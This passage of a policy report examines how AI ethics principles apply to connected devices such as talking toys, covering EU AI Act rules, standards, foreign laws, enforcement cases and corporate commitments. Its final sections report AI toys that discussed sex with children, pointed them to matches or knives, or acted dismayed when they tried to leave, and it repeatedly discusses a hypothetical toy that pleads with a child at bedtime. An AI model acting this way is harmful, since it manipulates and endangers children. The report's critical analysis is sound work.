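Security labels, which makers apply for voluntarily, are meant to help ordinary shoppers choose, for example, a labelled toy over an unlabelled one. Roberts notes that Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme began as voluntary and later became a requirement in government purchasing, which gives makers a stronger reason to apply. Like the British law, it requires a policy on reporting flaws. Japan has had a voluntary label since March 2025. In both countries, a company that breaks the rules can lose its label, but this penalty doesn't affect companies that never applied.

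The American label, the Cyber Trust Mark, has barely started. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for it in March 2024. Private companies are supposed to approve products on the FCC's behalf, under a lead administrator that recommends standards and tests. The first lead administrator submitted its recommendations and then had to be replaced. In April 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named the replacement, while staff were still reviewing the first administrator's recommendations.

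In August 2026 the FCC gave two more companies conditional approval to run the scheme, but none of the conditionally approved companies could yet approve a label. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), each still had to sign a trademark agreement and be accredited as a product certifier specifically for this programme. They could not apply for that accreditation until the FCC set up a process for it, and the FCC had not yet adopted the standards and tests they would use.

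Nearly two and a half years after the rules, no American toy could carry the mark. Britain took six years to get from its code to binding rules, so the delay does not prove that labels are slower than laws. But a label requires almost everything a law does, including agreed tests and competent testers, and it does not cover makers that do not want one.

### What AI ethics could borrow

The most useful lesson from device security is to start with very few rules. The British government first made binding only three of its 13 guidelines, choosing ones that outsiders could check, and left the rest voluntary. An AI ethics regulator could similarly start with the few parts of the OECD's or UNESCO's principles that can be checked and ignore the rest at first.

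Two of the British security rules would need little change to cover AI ethics, and neither would require anyone to define fairness or dignity. The law could require the talking toy's maker to publish a contact for reporting harmful replies and the time within which it will answer. ISO/IEC 42001 already includes a control on reporting harm, but a company can argue that it doesn't need that control. The law could also require the maker to publish a date until which it will keep the toy's server running, so that parents know when the toy may stop talking.

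Such rules would also be cheap to monitor. A small consultancy has followed hundreds of device makers for eight years, mostly by reading their websites, and its figures show which have done nothing. Someone could easily count how many toy makers publish a contact for reporting harmful replies, but could not track "respect for human autonomy" in this way. Making shops responsible for what they stock could also help, because there are far fewer large retailers than toy brands.

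The password rule is harder to copy for manipulative design. A password shared by every unit is widely recognised as a fault, and no company makes money from it, but a toy that pleads with a child at bedtime may sell more stories. Security mostly protects the maker and the family from the same attacker, whereas manipulation sets the maker's interests against the child's. Manufacturers that asked for security regulation would probably be less keen on a rule that reduced their sales.

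A password is also fixed, so a tester can record it, whereas a language model may answer well in the laboratory and then badly at home. A rule on the toy's replies would therefore need repeated tests and an acceptable failure rate, which would raise the same difficulties as a rule on fairness.

Expectations for AI ethics standards should also be modest. Device security had clear rules, an existing standard, large potential fines and fairly willing manufacturers. Even so, fewer than three in ten makers in the worldwide sample passed Copper Horse's stricter test in the year after the law took effect. The rest were failing to meet rules that required only a contact and a timetable on a web page.

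## Which AI ethics principles are now binding on consumer devices?

In the European Union, two ethical principles are now law for almost any connected device that uses AI. The maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must not manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm. Stricter duties, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, apply only to AI that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most speakers, televisions and toys. Other countries have written fewer rules for AI, but some have used older consumer and privacy laws against device makers.

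### Manipulation and disclosure

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break them unintentionally, because the effect counts as well as the aim. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

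The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. The talking toy that says it will be lonely is a harder case. It exploits a young child's attachment, but a regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely, and one late bedtime would be unlikely to meet that test. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, mention harm that builds up over time, but a regulator relying on them would need evidence from families over weeks or months.

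A speaker that recommends its maker's paid music service, or a television that automatically starts the next episode, is even less likely to meet this test. The ban therefore covers the worst cases and leaves most everyday persuasion to consumer law.

The duty to disclose in Article 50 does not depend on harm. The company must tell people clearly that they are dealing with AI, no later than their first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Most adults know that a smart speaker is a machine, so its maker may not have to do much. A television's voice assistant is similar, but the software that chooses which films to display probably doesn't "interact directly" with viewers.

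Companies cannot expect a five-year-old to know what a chatbot is, and under the recitals they should take age into account when they design AI for children. A notice on the box would not help a child who can't read, so the toy should probably explain aloud that it is a machine. A visiting friend should also hear this the first time she talks to the toy, but the toy may not detect that a different child is speaking. Disclosing that it is a machine also does not prevent the toy from pleading for another story.

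Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, which would include the toy's voice. Companies with systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. These marks help software recognise artificial recordings but are inaudible to a child.

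Two new bans have applied since 2 December, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can break the bans without intending this use, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A camera maker whose app edits photographs would need to test whether the app can produce them. The bans depend on what a product can do, which is rare in the law on other ethical aims.

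### Which devices are high-risk?

Providers of high-risk systems have much heavier duties. They must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Before selling a system, they must also assess whether it meets these requirements.

A consumer device can become high-risk through the EU's product laws if it meets two conditions. Its AI must be a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one, and the relevant law must require an outside body to assess the product. The laws cover toys and radio equipment, among other products, and radio equipment includes speakers, televisions and cameras with Wi-Fi.

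The EU amended these rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. High-risk duties for AI in products now start on 2 August 2028. Those for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment, start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late standards as one reason for the delay. The European Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards were available. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

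The amendments also narrow the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), such functions will not automatically face high-risk duties. Another new paragraph excludes products that need an outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

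The table applies the amended wording to some likely functions. The answers are interpretations, and a regulator or court might disagree.

| Function | Safety component? | High-risk as a product? |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker answers questions and plays music | No | No |
| A television recommends programmes | No | No |
| A speaker listens for a smoke alarm and calls for help | Probably | Probably not, because radio law requires outside assessment for other reasons |
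| AI in a toy stops its battery from overheating | Yes | Yes |
| A toy's chatbot talks to a child | Disputed | Depends on the answer to the first question |

Under the new exclusion, the maker of the speaker in the third row would probably have no high-risk duties under the AI Act, even though a family might rely on the speaker in a fire. Ordinary product safety law would still apply.

Even before the amendments, companies and lawyers disagreed about whether toys that use AI are high-risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Manufacturers of toys using AI set to face strict AI Act regime*, reported that the Commission had added a broad interpretation of "high-risk" to the draft toy safety law, and that the industry considered this inconsistent with the AI Act. *Toy safety regulation*, by the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, took the broad view that toys incorporating AI systems are high-risk.

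The 2026 recitals make that view harder to defend because they specify that putting AI into a regulated product does not in itself give the AI a safety function. The toy's maker would say that its chatbot is for play. A parent could reply that a chatbot that tells a child to taste the dishwasher tablets has failed in a way that endangers her health. This is a strong argument for treating the chatbot as a safety component, but it may not cover manipulation, because if the company is happy with the bedtime plea, the toy is working as intended and has not failed.

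The Commission has released draft guidelines on high-risk classification, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines would be a good place to settle how talking toys are classified, because small companies are unlikely to work that out from two regulations and their recitals.

The toy could also become high-risk because the AI Act lists emotion recognition from biometric data among its high-risk uses, and a voice can be biometric data. If the toy inferred from a tremor in the child's voice that she was sad, its maker could face high-risk duties from December 2027, whatever toy law required. If the language model drew the same conclusion from a transcript of her words, this rule would probably not apply, even though the child might hear the same reply.

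If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product model before its deadline, it can keep selling that product without the new duties unless the design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas describes this rule for AI systems in general, but it will be awkward to apply to connected devices, because replacing the toy's language model might count as a significant design change even though the toy looks identical.

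On fairness, the amendments allow companies to act but do not require them to. Makers of ordinary devices may now process sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The toy's engineers might use this rule to study recordings of children who stammer, if the poor recognition amounted to discrimination or harmed the children's rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the rule creates no obligation to look for bias, so a company whose device has a 16% failure rate for one group can still decide not to measure it.

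Accessibility law helps a little. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required new televisions with access to streaming services to offer an alternative to voice control. A viewer who stammers can therefore use a remote control, but the Act doesn't require speech recognition to work any better for her.

### What the toy safety regulation adds

The EU's new toy safety regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it applies only from 1 August 2030. Until then the 2009 toy safety directive remains in effect, and toys that companies put on the market under it before that date can stay on sale, according to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*. A talking toy launched in 2029 could therefore still be on sale after the new rules apply.

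The European Union deliberately left specific safety requirements for AI out of its new toy regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), and left them to the AI Act. The regulation sets detailed limits on chemicals but does not list things a toy must not say. Whether a toy is high-risk under the AI Act depends in turn on toy law.

EU toy safety law requires a safety assessment before a toy goes on sale. For toys that fall under the AI Act, the maker must take account of children's particular vulnerabilities and update the assessment when new information becomes available. A recital adds that the assessment should cover mental health risks from connected toys where appropriate. The European Parliament's *Toy safety* announcement highlights this point, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law. Article 25, which sets out the duty, lists chemical, physical, electrical and similar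 hazards and doesn't mention mental health.

*Talking Toys*, an analysis on the Italian legal site MediaLaws, concludes that the regulation adds less than it first appears to. It brings AI toys into a system of safety assessments and may add a duty to assess effects on mental health, while other laws still govern data and the AI's conduct. That seems right, though the toy's maker would at least have to write down what the toy might do to a lonely child, and an authority could demand the file, normally within 30 days.

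The rules on outside examination may discourage makers from being thorough. A maker can check its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements its assessment identified. If no such standards exist, an outside body must examine the toy. No harmonised standard covers a child's attachment to a chatbot, so a careful company that lists attachment as a hazard may have to pay for an examination, while a company that overlooks it may not. An authority would have to discover the omission before it could challenge the second company's assessment.

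According to a recital, following standards to avoid an outside examination should not change a toy's classification under the AI Act. A toy with an AI safety component would stay high-risk even if its maker did all the checks itself. A toy's classification therefore depends on what counts as a "safety component".

Every toy will also need a digital product passport, an online record that customers can open by scanning the toy or its packaging. The passport must remain available for ten years, even if the company goes bankrupt, and must link to an EU website where people can report dangerous products. Parents could use this website to report a harmful reply from a toy. This is similar to the reporting contact that worked for device security, except that reports go to the authorities and the maker has no deadline to answer them.

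### EN 18286 and the standards still missing

EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. It also covers procedures that Article 17 requires for other parts of the Act, including monitoring products after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73).

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*. They work for BSI, which sells services for both standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is about the organisation, while EN 18286 is about whether the provider's system ensures that each AI product in a defined set complies with the Act throughout its life.

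The two standards are also meant to benefit different people. ISO usually defines quality as meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while EN 18286 defines it as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. A sales manager might see a bedtime plea that sells more stories as good quality, but under EN 18286 the company would have to consider what the law requires for the child.

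Naderi and colleagues find a large overlap in the parts on leadership, planning, staff training and internal audits, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would already have done much of the groundwork. It would still need a strategy for complying with the Act, tests and technical documents for each system, and procedures for dealing with authorities. It also cannot omit legal duties the way it can omit ISO/IEC 42001 controls. EN 18286 does not replace a risk management standard or the procedure for assessing a product.

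In June 2025 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects by 31 August 2025. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced a 2023 request that had run into significant delays. By October 2026 only quality management had a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal. The table combines the request with BSI's list of drafts, and "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

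| Subject | Article | Document | What it could help decide for a high-risk toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Whether a remaining risk to a child is acceptable |
| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | Whether the training recordings include enough accents |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 | What the toy records, and how a person can intervene |
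| Accuracy, robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | How to measure and report speech recognition errors |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | How to protect the AI from attack |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited 14 October 2026 | Who is responsible for compliance, and what records they keep |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Not on BSI's list | How to check that the toy complies |

The missing standards are the most likely to affect what a device does. The Commission asked for objectively verifiable criteria and test methods where applicable, so the accuracy standard could improve on ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves little time.

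Exceptional measures that CEN-CENELEC adopted in October 2025 allow delayed drafts to skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This is reasonable in an emergency, but a standard might be published with a fault that a consumer group found during the enquiry.

Even a full set of standards would have little effect on an ordinary smart speaker, because all ten subjects concern high-risk AI. Naderi and colleagues judged that companies without high-risk AI could fully assess themselves against about 47% of the clauses in EN 18286 and could use another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% is the regulatory core, which has no real content without high-risk duties. A speaker maker could use the standard's method, but it would have no high-risk duties for the presumption of conformity to cover.

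The amendments also require the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws. A toy maker would find one document on AI and toy safety much more useful than separate standards for each, but would still have to wait for the committees to write it.

### Other countries' principles, several years later

South Korea has gone furthest towards the European approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI, which would cover the talking toy. It also requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would have little effect on a large speaker maker,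 though the publicity might.

Japan's 2025 AI promotion law has no penalties. Under it, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. Japan's 2019 ethical principles therefore have official backing but remain voluntary for a toy maker. The toy maker must still follow other Japanese laws, including those on privacy and product safety.

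China has turned more of its principles into rules about how AI behaves. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to take measures to prevent discrimination and to keep children from becoming overly dependent on the service. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. For audio, the label can be a spoken notice or a recognisable sound.

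In December 2025, China's internet regulator issued draft rules for human-like AI companions. They would prohibit companies from designing companions to replace human contact or cause addiction, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Users would have to be able to leave easily, and the companion would have to stop promptly when asked. That last requirement fits the bedtime problem better than anything in the AI Act, because a tester could say goodnight to the toy and see whether it stopped. The same regulator also controls political content, so it would protect a child's independence from a toy while limiting what the toy may tell her.

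Australia has moved away from broad binding rules on AI, though narrower ones have continued to develop. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped that approach in favour of existing laws and voluntary guidance. Industry codes that the online safety regulator can enforce require providers of AI companions to protect children from sexual conversations and from content that encourages self-harm.

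Britain still has no general AI law, but its planned reform of product safety could matter more for devices than its five AI principles. Mayer Brown's *UK Government Launches Consultation to Overhaul Existing Product Safety Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that safety assessments would have to cover risks from AI and specific hazards to children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Producers would test samples, investigate complaints and keep a register of them. The government could also designate voluntary standards, and products that met them would be presumed safe.

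The British consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and its measures are still proposals. The government also sought evidence on risks that arise after sale, such as those from automated decisions. Rules on these risks would fill an important gap for products that change through updates. Their effect would depend largely on whether "safety" includes psychological harm, a question the EU addresses only in a recital.

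In the United States, the Biden administration's Blueprint never became law, and the Trump administration abandoned its approach. States have acted instead. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. Their operators must also have a way to respond to users who express suicidal thoughts.

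California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires similar precautions against suicide. If the company knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must also remind the child every three hours that it is not human and to take a break. A five-year-old who plays for twenty minutes at a time would not hear this reminder. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

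SB 243 excludes stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant if they neither sustain a relationship over several conversations nor tend to provoke emotional responses. This sensibly separates a kitchen speaker from a toy that tells a child it misses them. A speaker could lose its exemption if an update gave its assistant a memory and a warmer personality.

Steve Padilla, the senator behind SB 243, introduced another bill in January 2026 that would ban the sale of toys with companion chatbots for four years while regulators worked out safety rules. A moratorium would avoid the problem of testing what a toy says, but would also keep careful companies off the market. At the federal level, a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, although the national law it called for would leave state rules on child safety in place.

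### Enforcement under older laws

Some of the clearest enforcement of ethical aims in connected devices comes from laws that do not mention AI. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case about Alexa under American children's privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to delete some data when parents asked. Amazon disputed the claims. The order required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete.

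The FTC pointed out that children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand them. The talking toy's engineers face the same conflict between accuracy and privacy. The principle sets recognise this conflict and call for companies to balance the two. In the Alexa case, an enforceable law settled at least one part of it. A company may not keep children's recordings against a parent's wishes in order to improve its product.

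Ring, Amazon's camera company, paid $5.8 million the same year to end a case brought by the FTC. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, used videos to train algorithms without consent, and failed to protect accounts from hackers. Ring also had to delete videos it should not have used and the algorithms it had developed from them. Few AI ethics standards have had such a direct, documented effect on a product.

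Going after one company at a time has limits because a settlement binds only the company that signs it. In 2017 the television manufacturer Vizio paid $2.2 million to the FTC and New Jersey over software that recorded what people watched on 11 million televisions. It had to delete much of the data and ask for clear consent in future, but its competitors could wait to see whether anybody would sue them. In December 2025 Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL over similar tracking. Samsung settled in early 2026 and agreed to seek Texans' express consent.

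Regulators have also acted against toys and companion chatbots. In 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator banned Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll, as a hidden surveillance device and told parents to destroy it. In September 2025 the FTC took action against the robot toy maker Apitor, whose app let a company in China collect children's locations without their parents' consent. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective way to keep children out.

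Suits about what a chatbot tells people are newer. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. A toy maker that printed "safe for children" on its box could face a similar claim. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states. The suits are at an early stage, so it is not yet clear how far consumer law can control what AI says.

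General law is usually enforced after the harm is done, which is a serious disadvantage for families. Amazon had already kept recordings for years before the Alexa case made it change how it treated them. But these laws already cover products that the AI Act's high-risk rules leave out, and authorities can act without proving that a speaker is a safety component. They work best when a company breaks a promise or misuses data, because both leave records. They help much less when a toy misunderstands a child's accent, because the maker probably promised her parents nothing about it.

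The table compares five common principles with the legal duties that apply to an ordinary speaker, television or toy. "General law" means consumer, safety, equality or privacy law that was not written for AI and may not cover every case.

| Jurisdiction | Transparency | Protection from manipulation | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Duty to disclose AI, since August 2026 | Ban where significant harm is likely | General law; AI duties for some safety components from August 2028 | General law; permission to test for bias | General law |
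| Britain | General law | General law | General law; reform proposed | General law | General law, with a children's code that covers connected toys |
| South Korea | Advance notice of generative AI; no fines in the first year | General law | General law; extra duties for high-impact AI | General law | General law |
| Japan | Voluntary principles | General law | General law | Voluntary principles | General law |
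| China | Labels on AI-generated content | Duty to prevent children's over-dependence on generative AI | General law | Duty to prevent discrimination in generative AI | General law |
| Australia | General law | General law; codes protect children from some AI companion content | General law | General law | General law |
| United States | Some states require AI companions to disclose that they are not human | General law; some state rules on AI companions | General law | General law | Federal children's privacy law; state laws |

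## Do companies that endorse the principles act on them?

Many more technology companies publish AI principles than publish evidence of applying them. There is also less evidence at each step from endorsement to the finished product. Researchers have checked the public statements of nearly 3,000 companies, but independent tests of AI toys cover only about a dozen products.

### Companies with principles of their own

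The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental performance, found that 77 of 200 influential technology companies (39%) had published AI principles in 2025, up from 52 (26%) in 2023 (*Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance*, 2026).

The principles count only if they are the company's own and apply to the whole group, according to Wikirate, a website that hosts the data. A web page or a human rights policy is an acceptable source, but an annual report isn't. If the talking toy's maker only endorsed the OECD's principles, it would not be among the 77, although the alliance would credit the endorsement under a separate heading.

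The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) gives earlier figures of 14 out of 100 companies in 2020 and 71 out of 200 in September 2024. The total rose by 19 in the year to September 2024 but by only 6 in the next assessment. The 2024 count was a pilot, so a change in method may explain part of the slowdown.

Pressure from investors seems to have helped persuade companies to publish principles. In 2022 a coalition of investors convened by the alliance began asking 44 companies to publish them, and 19 did within about a year and a half. Some told the coalition privately that its attention had prompted or sped up their decision. The alliance is reporting on its own campaign, though, and some of the 19 would probably have published principles anyway.

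Publishing principles is only the first of five elements that the alliance scores. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) lists the other four:

- a commitment to follow a regional or international framework
- respect for human rights within the principles
- human rights impact assessments of the company's AI
- disclosure of how the company governs AI

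Nearly 60% of the 200 companies met none of the five, and fewer than 13% met more than half. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* page reports that 24 companies meet the Alliance's expectations on AI governance, less than a third of the number that publish principles. The Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reports that none of the 200 showed it had comprehensively assessed how the AI it develops, buys or uses affects human rights.

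The sample includes several makers of consumer devices, but the published summaries do not give a separate count for them. HP and Samsung rank in the top ten, with overall scores of 60.7 and 58.8 out of 100. Those scores also cover subjects such as digital skills, taxes and greenhouse gas emissions, so they are weak evidence about the AI in a television. Toy buyers have more reason to worry about the children's rights scores, which were zero for 79% of the companies.

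Nintendo limits its use of AI without endorsing any AI principles, so a count of published principles would not capture its restraint. It has no separate AI policy, but it publicly avoids putting new generative AI tools into its game design. The alliance reports that Nintendo presents this as part of its brand, and that its executives have raised concerns about privacy and intellectual property.

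### Companies that name a framework

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a much larger study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examines whether companies follow rules set by others. It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, chosen mainly for their size and exposure to AI risks. A language model searched their reports, policies and websites and recorded an answer only if the documents stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

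The study found that 43.7% of the companies had a public AI strategy or guidelines, but only 13% said they followed a named governance framework. Communication services had the highest share following one, at 34.4%, followed by information technology at 26.6%, and most sectors were below 15%. One page of the study gives the overall share as 28.7% instead of 13%, which must be a mistake because the sector results don't support it.

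Among the companies that named a framework, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, 12% cited NIST's risk management framework, and 10% cited an AI standard from ISO and IEC. The last group is roughly 40 companies out of nearly 3,000. Many of the companies that cite the AI Act are acknowledging a legal duty rather than making a voluntary commitment.

This study has no separate sector for smart speakers and toys. A speaker maker might come under information technology, with software firms and chip makers, or under consumer goods, with carmakers and clothing brands. The sample also favours large companies, so it probably includes very few small toy makers.

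These two counts measure different things. A company that publishes its own principles but cites no outside framework would be among the alliance's 77 but not in the 13%, while a toy maker that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without publishing its own principles would be in the 13% but not among the 77. Neither figure therefore shows how many companies take AI ethics seriously, and the two can't meaningfully be added together.

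Fewer companies disclose the specific checks that would put a policy into practice. While 836 companies (28%) reported some kind of impact assessment, only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal register of the AI models they use. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO treat missing information as missing rather than assuming that the company does nothing. This is the right approach, but it means the study measures companies' disclosures more reliably than their practices.

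### Scoring promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and researching risks to society. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether all 16 companies had kept the commitments.

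The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses in its AI. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months earlier. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), where most published nothing that earned a point. They may have good reasons to keep such precautions secret.

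Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but several got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

The commitment most relevant to the talking toy, "protecting children", is also one of the vaguest, because the companies did not define what it involved. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step, so Meta earned one by working with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Such a point would hardly help a regulator judge how a toy speaks to a five-year-old.

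The score therefore measures public evidence of compliance, so a company that kept all its promises but published no evidence of it would score zero. The score also doesn't show what the promises changed. For example, every company reported what its models can do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

Under a second scheme, companies describe their own compliance. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 companies have been able to file reports on how they follow the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the reporting form, which covers topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

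Take-up was slow at first. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records 19 companies in the first group, published in April 2025. On 4 May 2026, the total was still only 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP.

At the end of that month the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version aimed partly at small companies, and announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. They include Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. A pledge to file a report is only an endorsement. Even a completed report contains the organisation's own answers, so it helps readers compare companies' methods but does not show that those methods work.

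The table compares five companies that sell consumer devices. The last column shows whether the investors' coalition described the company as actively discussing AI ethics with it in late 2025.

| Company | Score on White House commitments | Pledged to use the new Hiroshima form, May 2026 | Active in talks with investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No |
| Apple | 13% | No | No |
| Google | 77% | No | No |
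| Meta | 67% | No | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Yes |

Google has the highest score of the five but no "yes" in either of the other columns. Companies missing from the May list may have filed a report under the earlier version or joined later. Still, these companies would rank differently depending on which single sign of commitment was used to judge them. The signs also all describe the company as a whole, so a family couldn't use them to determine whether a particular speaker is safe for a child.

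### Does a code of ethics change what developers decide?

A published principle might still influence a company's conduct if its engineers kept it in mind. Mittelstadt cited an experiment on this point, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, for which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

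Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at an invented company and decided what to do in 11 situations. One was about collecting users' data and another was about honesty towards a customer. In a third, modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the developer could write software that cheats an official test. About half the participants, chosen at random, learned that the company was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

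The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. This was still true when the researchers left out the students who had hardly looked at the code.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general reminder, which is a harder test than comparing a code with nothing. Earlier studies in other professions had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

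A news story may have had more influence than the code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But the finding suggests that a toy company's engineers might learn more from transcripts of inappropriate responses by another company's toy than from a list of principles.

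The study is eight years old, and its scenarios concern ordinary software work, not how a machine should talk to people. It also measured what participants said they would do, and they answered without a deadline or a manager who wanted the product finished.

### What AI toys said when somebody tested them

US PIRG, an American consumer group, has tested AI toys in two consecutive annual reports. The first, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), examined four products for children aged 3 to 12: Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio; Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; and two small robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI.

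Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that some of the toys discussed sex in depth, suggested where a child could find matches or knives, or acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. That last behaviour closely resembles the bedtime plea of the invented talking toy. Kumma had the weakest safeguards. Combs (2025) reports that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match, and that sexual conversations came up in sessions longer than ten minutes.

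OpenAI and FoloToy responded quickly. OpenAI, whose technology the Kumma bear used, suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling Kumma for a time, carried out an internal safety audit and changed the toy. The news report *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* says Kumma was back on sale by December 2025, when a new test found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual practices.

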